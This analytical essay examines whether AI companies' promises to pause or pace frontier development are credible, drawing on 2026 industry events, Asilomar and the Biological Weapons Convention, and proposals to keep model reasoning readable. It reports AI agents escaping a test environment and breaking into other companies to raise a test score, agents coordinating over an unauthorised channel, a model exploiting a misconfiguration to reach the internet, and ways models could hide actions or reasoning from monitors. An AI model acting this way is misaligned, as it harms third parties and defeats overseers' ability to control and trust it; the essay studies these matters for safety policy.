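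But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, and the old policy made some allowance for reckless ones. Under the first version, Anthropic might loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency if another actor was scaling up AI recklessly. From version 2.0, in October 2024, it might also lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. The newsletter Transformer headlined its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. The new condition is also hard to check, because the size of a company's lead depends partly on models that its competitors have not released. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company believes it can build AI safely and would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier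 Essay*, found no explanation of why Amodei thinks the company would notice that it was wrong and then stop.

Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency, which arises when the best plan to announce is no longer the best plan to follow when the time comes. Suppose that Alder promises to pause for six months if its safeguards are not ready. At first its models earn little, and a pause would cost $50 million. It could expect to lose $500 million if it broke the promise in secret, so it intends to keep it. Three years later a pause would cost $300 million. Alder would still expect to lose more by cheating in secret than by pausing, but it wrote the policy and can publish a new version without the promise. If the resulting bad press and staff departures would cost $150 million, Alder saves $150 million by dropping the promise instead of pausing.

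The company therefore has an incentive to keep the promise only if it would lose less by keeping it than p × L, the expected loss from breaking it, and less than it would lose by rewriting it. Better monitoring raises p but doesn't deter rewriting, which a company can do openly. A promise that a company can rewrite is thus weakest when keeping it would mean a large loss. For a promise to pause, that is usually when the models are most powerful.

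The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions in the policy's first 29 months and five more between February and July 2026. Some of those changes may be minor, and a policy that relies on a young science has to change as tests improve. Anthropic also publishes marked-up comparisons that show what changed in most versions. It could make the policy harder to weaken while still allowing changes, for example by giving six months' notice before any weaker rule took effect, or by requiring the consent of someone outside the company.

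### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of hacking ability, the company's AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into at least two other companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on the test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reported that METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents had communicated over an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the attack.

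Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the breach had forced the company to pause training. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. The pause covered the training that prepares models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also got into other organisations' systems, reported on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations.

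OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the start of the pause to 2 September. But The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement that puts the restart on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That suggests it began on 20 September, the date in earlier reports.

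At the end of September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned update to its most advanced model. The company was not satisfied with how well the model stayed "within scope and authorization" or how it reported its actions to users, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November.

Anthropic then delayed its next frontier model. On 30 November Amodei announced that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, would start in January instead of November. He said no incident had prompted the delay. According to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, smaller research projects are continuing, and Anthropic will extend the delay if its safety and security work has not progressed enough by January. It has also postponed the general release of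 some advanced models.

| Measure | Dates | What stopped | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first training pause | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning for models due for release; the largest planned run waited until 28 August | Over |
| Anthropic's pause of some training | Several weeks, reported 31 August | Higher-risk environments for reinforcement learning | Anthropic put its length at several weeks |
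| OpenAI's second training pause | 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and much internal use of its most capable models | Over |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | Public release | Scrapped; successor released 17 November |
| Anthropic's next frontier model | November to January at the earliest | Pretraining | Still in force |

### What outsiders could check, and what the pauses cost

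Outsiders could verify the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, because anyone can see whether a product is on sale, but they had to rely on OpenAI's account of the reason.

Outsiders also had to rely on OpenAI's own statements about its training pauses. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not say so publicly until 23 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). That 22-day delay was twice as long as the pause itself. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that look for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, had better access than most. In a pilot review earlier in the year, they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they said on 22 October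 that they had not verified the fixes.

Outsiders cannot tell whether November was ever a realistic start date for the training that Anthropic delayed, because a training schedule is an internal plan and the company announced the delay on the last day of that month. The delay would be easier to check if Anthropic had published the original date in advance.

The costs are uncertain because neither company has published a figure. The pause lasted only 11 days, and OpenAI spent it on repairs it needed anyway. When OpenAI had its own agents attack its defences, they found ways to escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra left a gap of about seven weeks before its replacement arrived, but giving up some of those sales may have been worthwhile, since business customers don't want a model that exceeds its instructions.

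Anthropic seems to have given up more. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei argued that a six-week delay is substantial when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The company is also moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects. Yet investors did not appear to mind. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but if delay does please investors, Anthropic gave up less than it seems to have. The delay would then be a less convincing signal of sincerity, but easier for the company to keep up.

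Accidents set off both of OpenAI's training pauses, whereas an if-then commitment calls for a pause when a test shows that a model has crossed a threshold the company named in advance. Anthropic's delay is closer to such a commitment because the company raised the standards it must meet before it trains the next model. However, Anthropic wrote those standards itself and will decide in January whether it has met them.

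### Pacing the frontier

A company that stops alone bears all the losses from stopping, so much of the debate in 2026 was about stopping or slowing together. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to back an international project to create the technical and legal tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer Simon Willison later gave the figure as 1,324. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

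The letter did not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. Its stated reason for the tools was that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI systems above a specified level of capability are developed in a country or worldwide. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company and said it expected that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Neither the letter nor OpenAI's statement committed anyone to slowing down.

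On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement) and progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. The Hugging Face attack had done little economic damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

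He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like that of employees, which Anthropic committed to doing on its own;
- companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments;
- democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

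Amodei said that pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe and having outsiders confirm it, not halting training or technical progress.

Altman replied that he agreed on the need to pace frontier development and would match the commitment on evaluators (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". But he later thought research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding products would do little about recursive self-improvement, which takes place inside the companies. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed to Meta's delay of a model as an example (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Zuckerberg Says Meta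 Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

### "I will if you will"

The chief executives who agreed with Amodei were close to making a conditional commitment, which works only if each company can see what the others do. Suppose Alder and Birch have each said "I will wait if you will", and Birch starts training too if it discovers in time that Alder has cheated. The table shows Alder's average earnings for different chances of discovery.

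| Alder's choice | Birch never finds out | Birch finds out 40% of the time | Birch finds out 50% of the time | Birch always finds out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | $1,000 million | $1,000 million | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| Rush in secret | $1,400 million | $1,040 million | $950 million | $500 million |

Each increase of ten percentage points in Birch's chance of finding out reduces Alder's expected earnings from cheating by $90 million. Waiting becomes the better choice for Alder when that chance passes about 44%. Below that, Alder gains by cheating, and Birch can work this out, so it has no reason to wait either. The promise then fails even if both companies would have liked to keep it. The only penalty for cheating is that the rival stops waiting, so the rival has to be able to detect it.

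Discovery also has to come early enough. If a competitor had promised in September to pause for as long as OpenAI did, and relied on OpenAI's public statements, it would have stayed paused for 22 days after OpenAI resumed work. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for making any commitment on pace verifiable. They could shorten that delay if they were free to tell competitors what they saw.

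On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that the companies commit to not crossing certain limits until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, as *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reported. To give the companies a common measure, he would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, or unit of text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

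OpenAI published the log perplexity of its models on a fixed sample of internal code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the point at which models began consistently solving long-standing open problems in mathematics. Companies usually keep such figures secret, and Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. The disclosure is a more credible signal because it put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, though a small one. Microsoft's AI division may have responded in kind. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* says the division reported a score of 0.819 for one of its models on the same test data.

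A limit on perplexity might still be hard to apply across companies. They split text into tokens differently and train on different data, so their scores may not be comparable. The limit would also miss progress made after pretraining. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because nearly all the progress came from later stages of training. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed most of that progress. Pachocki wants to combine several measures for this reason. His essay did not announce any agreement between companies.

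### The antitrust problem

Even companies that trusted one another might not be allowed to agree to pause or slow down. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and an agreement to delay new models could look like an agreement to restrict supply. A safety motive may not make it lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a ban on competitive bidding was lawful because it protected public safety.

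*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, describes a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause if a model fails. Other developers hear of the failure and pause related work too. They all study the danger and resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett consider the scheme promising but name antitrust law as a particular obstacle.

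A company that pauses on its own runs little antitrust risk, because the law applies to agreements. A promise to pause if a competitor does too is much closer to an offer that the competitor can accept. This conditional promise best solves the commitment problem, but it also carries the greatest legal risk. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying he thinks companies should work together voluntarily on standards in the meantime.

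Some critics think it is good that antitrust law hinders pacing. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would benefit Anthropic and other established companies, because new companies could not afford to meet the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it down. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. A slower race tends to preserve the leader's position, so the proposal is weaker evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than it would be from a company that was behind, though it could still reduce the danger.

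A law that bound every company would avoid most of the antitrust problem, since the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. Amodei asks for such a law in his November essay. Among other things, it would make companies wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help develop more powerful ones. Until there is such a law, Anthropic will try its own 14-day waiting period.

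Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found a 14-day wait so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point of greatest danger. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra "year or two" that Amodei had hoped for in September. These totals are upper limits, because other research would continue during each wait. The difference between the two waiting periods roughly shows how much longer Anthropic would be willing to wait if its competitors had to wait too.

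## Two earlier promises about biological research

Amodei's plan depends on rivals holding back together. Biologists and governments have tried something similar, long enough ago that we can judge the results. In 1974 molecular biologists agreed to put off certain experiments, and there is no record that anyone broke the agreement. In 1972 governments began signing a treaty against biological weapons, but the Soviet Union, one of its first members, ran a secret weapons programme for about twenty years.

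### The pause of 1974

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. By 1973 a new technique had made this much easier, and some of its users worried that they might create a dangerous microbe by accident. The US National Academy of Sciences set up a committee on the risks under Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already put off one of his own experiments after a colleague objected.

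In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists worldwide to defer two kinds of experiment: those that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to form toxins, and those that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself. The delay would last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. They also asked for an international conference and for guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of such research. They acknowledged that nobody had demonstrated the risk.

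All eleven signatories promised to hold back too. They included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the new technique, so they probably gave up more by waiting than most scientists did. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a study of what the episode might teach people who work on AI risk, reports that the committee kept its list of experiments short partly so that others would accept it.

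In February 1975 about 150 people from 15 countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. On the last evening a law professor explained what might happen to scientists if their work hurt someone. Grace reports that the talk frightened the participants and encouraged them to produce recommendations the next day. They voted overwhelmingly to resume most experiments, with precautions that matched the estimated risk, and to keep putting off the most dangerous ones. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that were stricter than the conference's recommendations (NIH 1976).

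### Why scientists complied

*Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's paper for a US bioethics commission, reports no known violation of the voluntary pause. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the pause "universally observed". Nobody enforced it, so these accounts can show only that no breach came to light.

Still, a scientist would have gained little from a secret breach, because scientists build careers on published results, and publishing one of the deferred experiments would have revealed the breach. In the compliance condition, G < p × L, a cheat could collect the gain (G) only by publishing, which raised the chance of detection (p) to nearly 100%. Scientists also gave up little by waiting, because the pause lasted only seven months.

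The 1976 guidelines gave scientists more to lose if they broke the rules. The NIH funded most recombinant DNA research and could withdraw its money. University biosafety committees oversaw the work, and from 1978 each had to include at least two outsiders representing the surrounding community, according to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. The NIH's director also planned to ask journal editors to have authors describe their safety precautions. A scientist who had ignored the rules would then have had to lie in print or conspicuously omit the description.

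The first documented breach came within a year. In early 1977 two researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) copied rat genes with a laboratory tool that an NIH committee had provisionally approved but the director had not yet certified. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported the researchers' claim that they destroyed the material from the best-known experiment as soon as they realised their error. According to Cook-Deegan's chronology, however, the subject came up at a laboratory meeting on 4 February and the head of the laboratory confirmed with the NIH on 1 March that the tool was uncertified, but the material was not destroyed until 19 March. The laboratory's directors repeated the work with a certified tool and announced in May that they had copied the gene, without mentioning the first attempt.

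The breach became public on 30 September because a journalist at *Science* exposed it, not because of the rules. Senate hearings followed, but the university and the NIH took no further action, perhaps because the experiment had posed no real danger and the mistake was innocent at first. Years later, a patent lawsuit turned up facts that the university's and the NIH's investigations had missed.

Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School, who thought the dangers imaginary, fared worse. A document was missing from the NIH's files, and his grants for recombinant DNA research were on hold for five months before investigators cleared him. Cook-Deegan calls it unethical that Thomas misled Harvard's biosafety committee into believing that its approval process was holding up his grants. But he had followed the safety guidelines, so the hold was in effect a penalty for a breach that never happened.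 In the fuller version of the compliance condition, q stands for the risk of such a penalty.

Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, deliberately broke the guidelines in 1980 by putting recombinant DNA into two patients abroad. He resigned as head of his department, lost several grants, and for three years had to attach the investigation's report to many of his research proposals. Cook-Deegan considers his violation of the rules on human subjects much more serious than his breach of the DNA guidelines, so Cline might have received a lighter punishment for breaching the guidelines alone.

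### Companies without grants to lose

The guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal research money. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, and none reached the floor of either house. Several towns and two states passed rules of their own. The federal government tried an incentive. *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* explains that the government had no power to make private laboratories comply, but could offer faster patent processing to applicants who certified that they did, in whole or in part. From January 1980, companies could also register experiments with the NIH, which promised to protect their trade secrets.

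Grace concludes that companies apparently always followed the guidelines, and more rigorously than most universities, because they had strong incentives and more money to spend on safety. David Baltimore, an organiser of Asilomar, told Grace that everyone in the industry had obeyed every recommendation of the NIH's advisory committee. But he was speaking from memory and had a stake in the scheme's reputation, and a company that cheated had no obligation to register anything.

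Compliance was also getting easier. The experiments proved much safer than people had feared, and the NIH relaxed the rules in 1978 and repeatedly afterwards. Anyone could propose a change, but the NIH had to publish the proposal at least 30 days before its advisory committee discussed it in public, and a federal official made the final decision. Unlike Anthropic, which can rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy alone, the researchers who had to follow the NIH rules couldn't change them on their own.

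### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature on 10 April 1972. It took effect on 26 March 1975, after 22 governments had ratified it, including those of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's overview, *The Biological Weapons Convention*. Members promise not to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, and to destroy any they have or divert them to peaceful use. Cross (2021) explains that the ban on biological agents covers only purposes and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The same laboratory work can therefore be legal or illegal, depending on its purpose.

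The original British proposal included on-site inspections. In 1971 the Soviet Union agreed to support a treaty, but only without inspections, and the United States and Britain gave way because a ban without the Soviet Union would have achieved little. Cross notes that American officials had thought the Soviet Union unlikely to accept any on-site verification. A member that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Both p and L were therefore low from the start.

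The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and ratified it in 1975, but built up a large biological weapons programme. Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation, ran part of it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's four major institutes, defected to the West in October 1989, and another senior insider, Ken Alibek, later followed. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had had an offensive programme for twenty years (Paris 2002). Russia now denies any illegal development or production, according to the *Russia Biological Overview* by NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats.

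Most of what outsiders know about the programme comes from people who worked in it. CSWMD, a research centre at the US National Defense University, points out that even Biopreparat's managers lacked clearance for the highest-level decisions. Defectors could describe the work in their own institutes but knew much less about why the leadership had ordered it.

Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) judge the treaty more kindly in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, counting both Asilomar and the BWC as successes. They note that in 50 years there has been no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent. But the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of biological weapons in war. The BWC added a promise not to make or keep them, and the Soviet Union broke that promise the whole time it belonged to the treaty.

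### Could inspections have worked?

In 1991 the treaty's members asked a group of experts to study possible ways to verify compliance. Supporters of inspections considered the group's report encouraging, while others found it inconclusive. In 1995 negotiators began work on a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty. The talks failed after the United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001, as Whitehair and Brugger describe in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*.

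The American government argued that the protocol would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would endanger national security and confidential business information, according to International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001). The government added in a later statement, reproduced by the disarmament research group the Acronym Institute, that the protocol would never have hampered states that join the treaty and then ignore it.

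Other governments thought the draft flawed but reasonable. NTI reports that they considered its inspections intrusive enough to increase confidence while still protecting security and trade secrets. Some wanted to go ahead without the United States, but the chairman saw no point in doing so without one of the world's largest biotechnology industries. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the treaty's review conference broke up in uproar without a final declaration (Brugger, *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End*). Dando and Whitby (2025) still think an effective treaty will probably need declarations, visits and inspections like those of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

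Arithmetic supports part of each side's case. Suppose each visit has a 20% chance of exposing a secret programme and a 5% chance of wrongly incriminating an honest state. Ten independent visits would have an 89% chance of exposing the programme, so weak inspections can add up to a strong deterrent. But they would also have a 40% chance of incriminating the honest state at least once, which is a serious problem when the same equipment can serve peaceful and military ends. And if a cheating state does all its illegal work at a site inspectors never visit, ten visits are no more likely to catch it than one. The American objection is strongest here, although a programme as large as the Soviet one would have been harder to keep away from inspectors than a single laboratory.

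No inspection protocol could have exposed the Soviet programme in the 1970s, because the Soviet Union would not have joined a treaty that allowed inspections.

### Which conditions AI companies share

| Condition | Recombinant DNA research | Biological weapons | Frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial stakes | Low at first, then rising quickly | Low for the weapons; inspections might expose trade secrets | Very high |
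| Secrecy | Low, because scientists gain by publishing | High | High for research and unreleased models |
| Number of actors | A small field | 22 states at first, 188 now | A handful of leading companies |
| Outside power over funding | Strong over NIH grantees, weak over companies | None over a major state | Mostly with investors and customers |

AI companies share one of the biologists' advantages, their small number. Grace cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspects that the field's small size made voluntary agreement easier in 1975, but that stronger competition and commercial pressure would make it harder today. The biologists had commercial interests too. At the time of Asilomar, Stanford and UCSF had a patent pending on the new technique. According to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), one person who knew about the pending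 patent kept quiet because the conference might have looked like a way to lift the pause and profit from it.

Secrecy is a bigger difference. A biologist who broke the pause had to publish to gain much from it, but an AI company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research. Because its G doesn't depend on telling anyone, the company is closer in this respect to the Soviet Union than to Berg's colleagues.

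No public body controls AI companies' money as the NIH controlled the biologists' grants. Grace thinks this control plausibly mattered a good deal to the guidelines, but notes that scientists had also kept to the pause, which nobody enforced. The early biotechnology companies are a closer match for AI companies, and their apparent compliance is encouraging. But the rules they followed let them continue most of their work and loosened over time. An AI company that kept a promise to pause would give up much more, and the sacrifice would grow as its models improved.

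Another difference Grace saw in 2015 was that eminent biologists had led the effort on recombinant DNA, while AI researchers rarely led action on AI risk. That difference has narrowed because the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in 2026.

People who draw lessons for AI disagree about how reassuring Asilomar is. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* concludes that oversight and innovation can go together. Grace is more cautious and considers it unclear whether the scientists would have halted a large part of their research if it had looked seriously dangerous, because many of them wanted to continue their experiments and avoid outside regulation. Cook-Deegan, writing about human cloning, similarly thought that scientists would accept a short delay much more readily than a permanent limit. On this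 evidence, Asilomar is a better precedent for Anthropic's delay of a few weeks than for the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain.

The BWC's main lesson for AI concerns verification. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which studies the treaty as a precedent for AI governance, emphasises that the BWC has no formal way to verify compliance. Verification may be easier for AI in one respect, since *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers it relatively tractable for development that needs very large numbers of specialised chips. But inspectors would have to work quickly, because the leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart, whereas the BWC had been in force for more than 14 years when Pasechnik defected.

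## A proposed norm against AI models with unreadable reasoning

Before they answer, today's most capable models write out much of their reasoning in words people can read. Some AI researchers now propose a norm that companies refrain from designs and training methods that would make this reasoning unreadable, much as Berg's committee asked biologists to refrain from certain experiments. Compliance is harder to check than it was for the biologists' pause, because a company can sell a model without revealing how it reasons.

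### How a model reasons in words

A language model puts its input through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Its depth, the number of steps it can take in a row, limits how far it can reason in one pass. To go further, it writes down an intermediate result, reads it back and continues. These notes are called the chain of thought. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares them to the working a person jots down during a hard maths problem.

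Suppose a problem takes 1,000 steps in a row and a model has a depth of 100. The model needs about ten passes and writes a note after each. If its designers run the work through the same layers twice per pass, its depth is 200 and it needs about five passes. If the model can carry its internal numbers directly from one pass to the next, it could in principle take all 1,000 steps without writing anything. Researchers call this wordless reasoning neuralese, a term that Jacob Andreas and his co-authors used in 2017 for the numerical messages that AI agents sent each other.

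Monitorability is the degree to which people, or other AI models, can read a model's reasoning and check it for misbehaviour. It is greatest for harms that take complex reasoning, because a model of the usual design cannot reason at length without writing. A model can do simpler harm without leaving a trace in its written reasoning. OpenAI said in 2025 that reading chains of thought had helped it catch misbehaviour while training a new model. According to Mint's *AI models that don't explain themselves*, written reasoning also helped researchers work out how and why the agents had attacked Hugging Face. But the reasoning has to be read in time, and Hashim notes that many people think better monitoring could have ended the attack much sooner.

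Training can also make a model's reasoning misleading, even without a new design. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the grader also sees the reasoning and marks down anything suspicious, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while behaving as before. Developers can avoid this pressure by showing the grader only the model's answers and actions.

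Even a company that does so and avoids neuralese may find that its models become harder to read. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) used two rough indicators, how well a model solves problems without writing anything down and how well it can control the contents of its chain of thought. Models that were better at predicting text were also better at solving problems without writing, as were models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the chain of thought. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. The norm could therefore slow the loss of monitorability, but probably not prevent it.

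### From advice to a proposed norm

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), whose contributors included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued for protecting readable reasoning because a model that thinks in human language offers a unique opportunity to look for an intent to misbehave. Monitoring lets some misbehaviour through, but so does every other known method of oversight. Because the opportunity might be fragile, the paper recommended more research, and investment in monitoring alongside existing methods. It also recommended that frontier developers "consider the impact of development decisions" on monitorability. A company can consider the impact and go ahead anyway, so it would be almost impossible to catch one ignoring this advice.

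In January 2026 the industry's own association went further. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommended that developers:

- create standard tests of monitorability and publish the results;
- prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice";
- prefer designs that need a written chain of thought for long reasoning, until researchers can read a model's internal numbers equally well;
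- use monitorability scores when they choose algorithms, data and designs.

These norms are an improvement because they concern identifiable decisions. However, the second and third begin with "all else equal", and the Frontier Model Forum adds that other considerations may override several of its recommendations. All else is rarely equal when a design saves money, so a company could adopt neuralese for its efficiency and say that it had judged monitorability less important.

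The first public test came on 1 September, when The Information reported that OpenAI had built GPT-6 Astra with a technique called recurrent depth. Its anonymous source described a design like the second one in the example above, in which the model reuses its layers and has less need to write notes. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that Astra's depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4" but, as Hashim points out, did not deny that Astra used recurrence.

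If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning, and calling it a neuralese model would be wrong. But Mint reports that OpenAI said its ability to monitor Astra had "decreased" from the previous model. Some critics thought that no company should take even a small step of this kind to improve performance. They have a point about credibility, because rivals can tell when a company has broken a rule of "no recurrence", while a rule of "not too much recurrence" leaves each company to set its own limit.

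In October, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, asked the company in an open letter to preserve the monitorability of its frontier models. They also asked OpenAI to keep its promises on outside auditors and to stay open to outside safety researchers, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. In a reply on 9 October, which Financial Express reproduced, OpenAI agreed that "preserving the monitorability of frontier models requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI".

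In that sentence, OpenAI acknowledges that it ought to make a commitment, but it doesn't make one. It sets no limit on depth and doesn't list the companies whose agreement would be enough to bind it. As thezvi observes, OpenAI would have expressed strong support for the letter's requests whether or not it meant it.

Support for a stricter norm has come mostly from individuals. Before his dismissal, Balesni endorsed a proposal that the industry avoid neuralese. He put the risk of human extinction above 10% and ranked the proposal among the most useful things companies could do to reduce it. According to a post that thezvi quotes, all three dismissed researchers had central roles in the effort to agree on a monitorability standard across companies. The Forum's brief seems to be the closest developers have come to a joint position, and it lets each developer decide for itself.

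### Ban the design or test the result?

People who want a firmer promise disagree about what it should cover. The opening post of the online discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* proposes that companies use a model internally only if it fails to carry out difficult sabotage without a monitor catching it, even after testers have tried hard to bring out its abilities. The monitor could read the chain of thought or use any other technique the company uses in practice. A company could therefore build a neuralese model if it had also learned to read neuralese. Optimists and pessimists about neuralese could sign the same promise, because each side expects the tests to prove it right.

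According to one reply, a promise not to train neuralese models at all would be better, mainly because of timing. A test of results comes after the company has paid for the model and wants to use it. Staff would have to argue over whether the testers had tried hard enough, and the remedy for failure might be to retrain the model with another design. On this view, such decisions would favour deployment every time. The same time inconsistency weakens promises to pause. A ban on the design takes effect before the company has spent the money, when the promise is easiest to keep.

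The reply also points out that tests cover only the kinds of misbehaviour someone thought to test for, while people reading a chain of thought may notice something they weren't looking for.

The original poster answered that it is easier to get a design withdrawn once there is clear evidence that it does harm. That is true if the evidence arrives in time, but the reply they were answering suggests it may not, because a neuralese design could start out no harder to monitor and then get worse faster with each generation. By the time anyone noticed the trend, the company might have built several models on the design.

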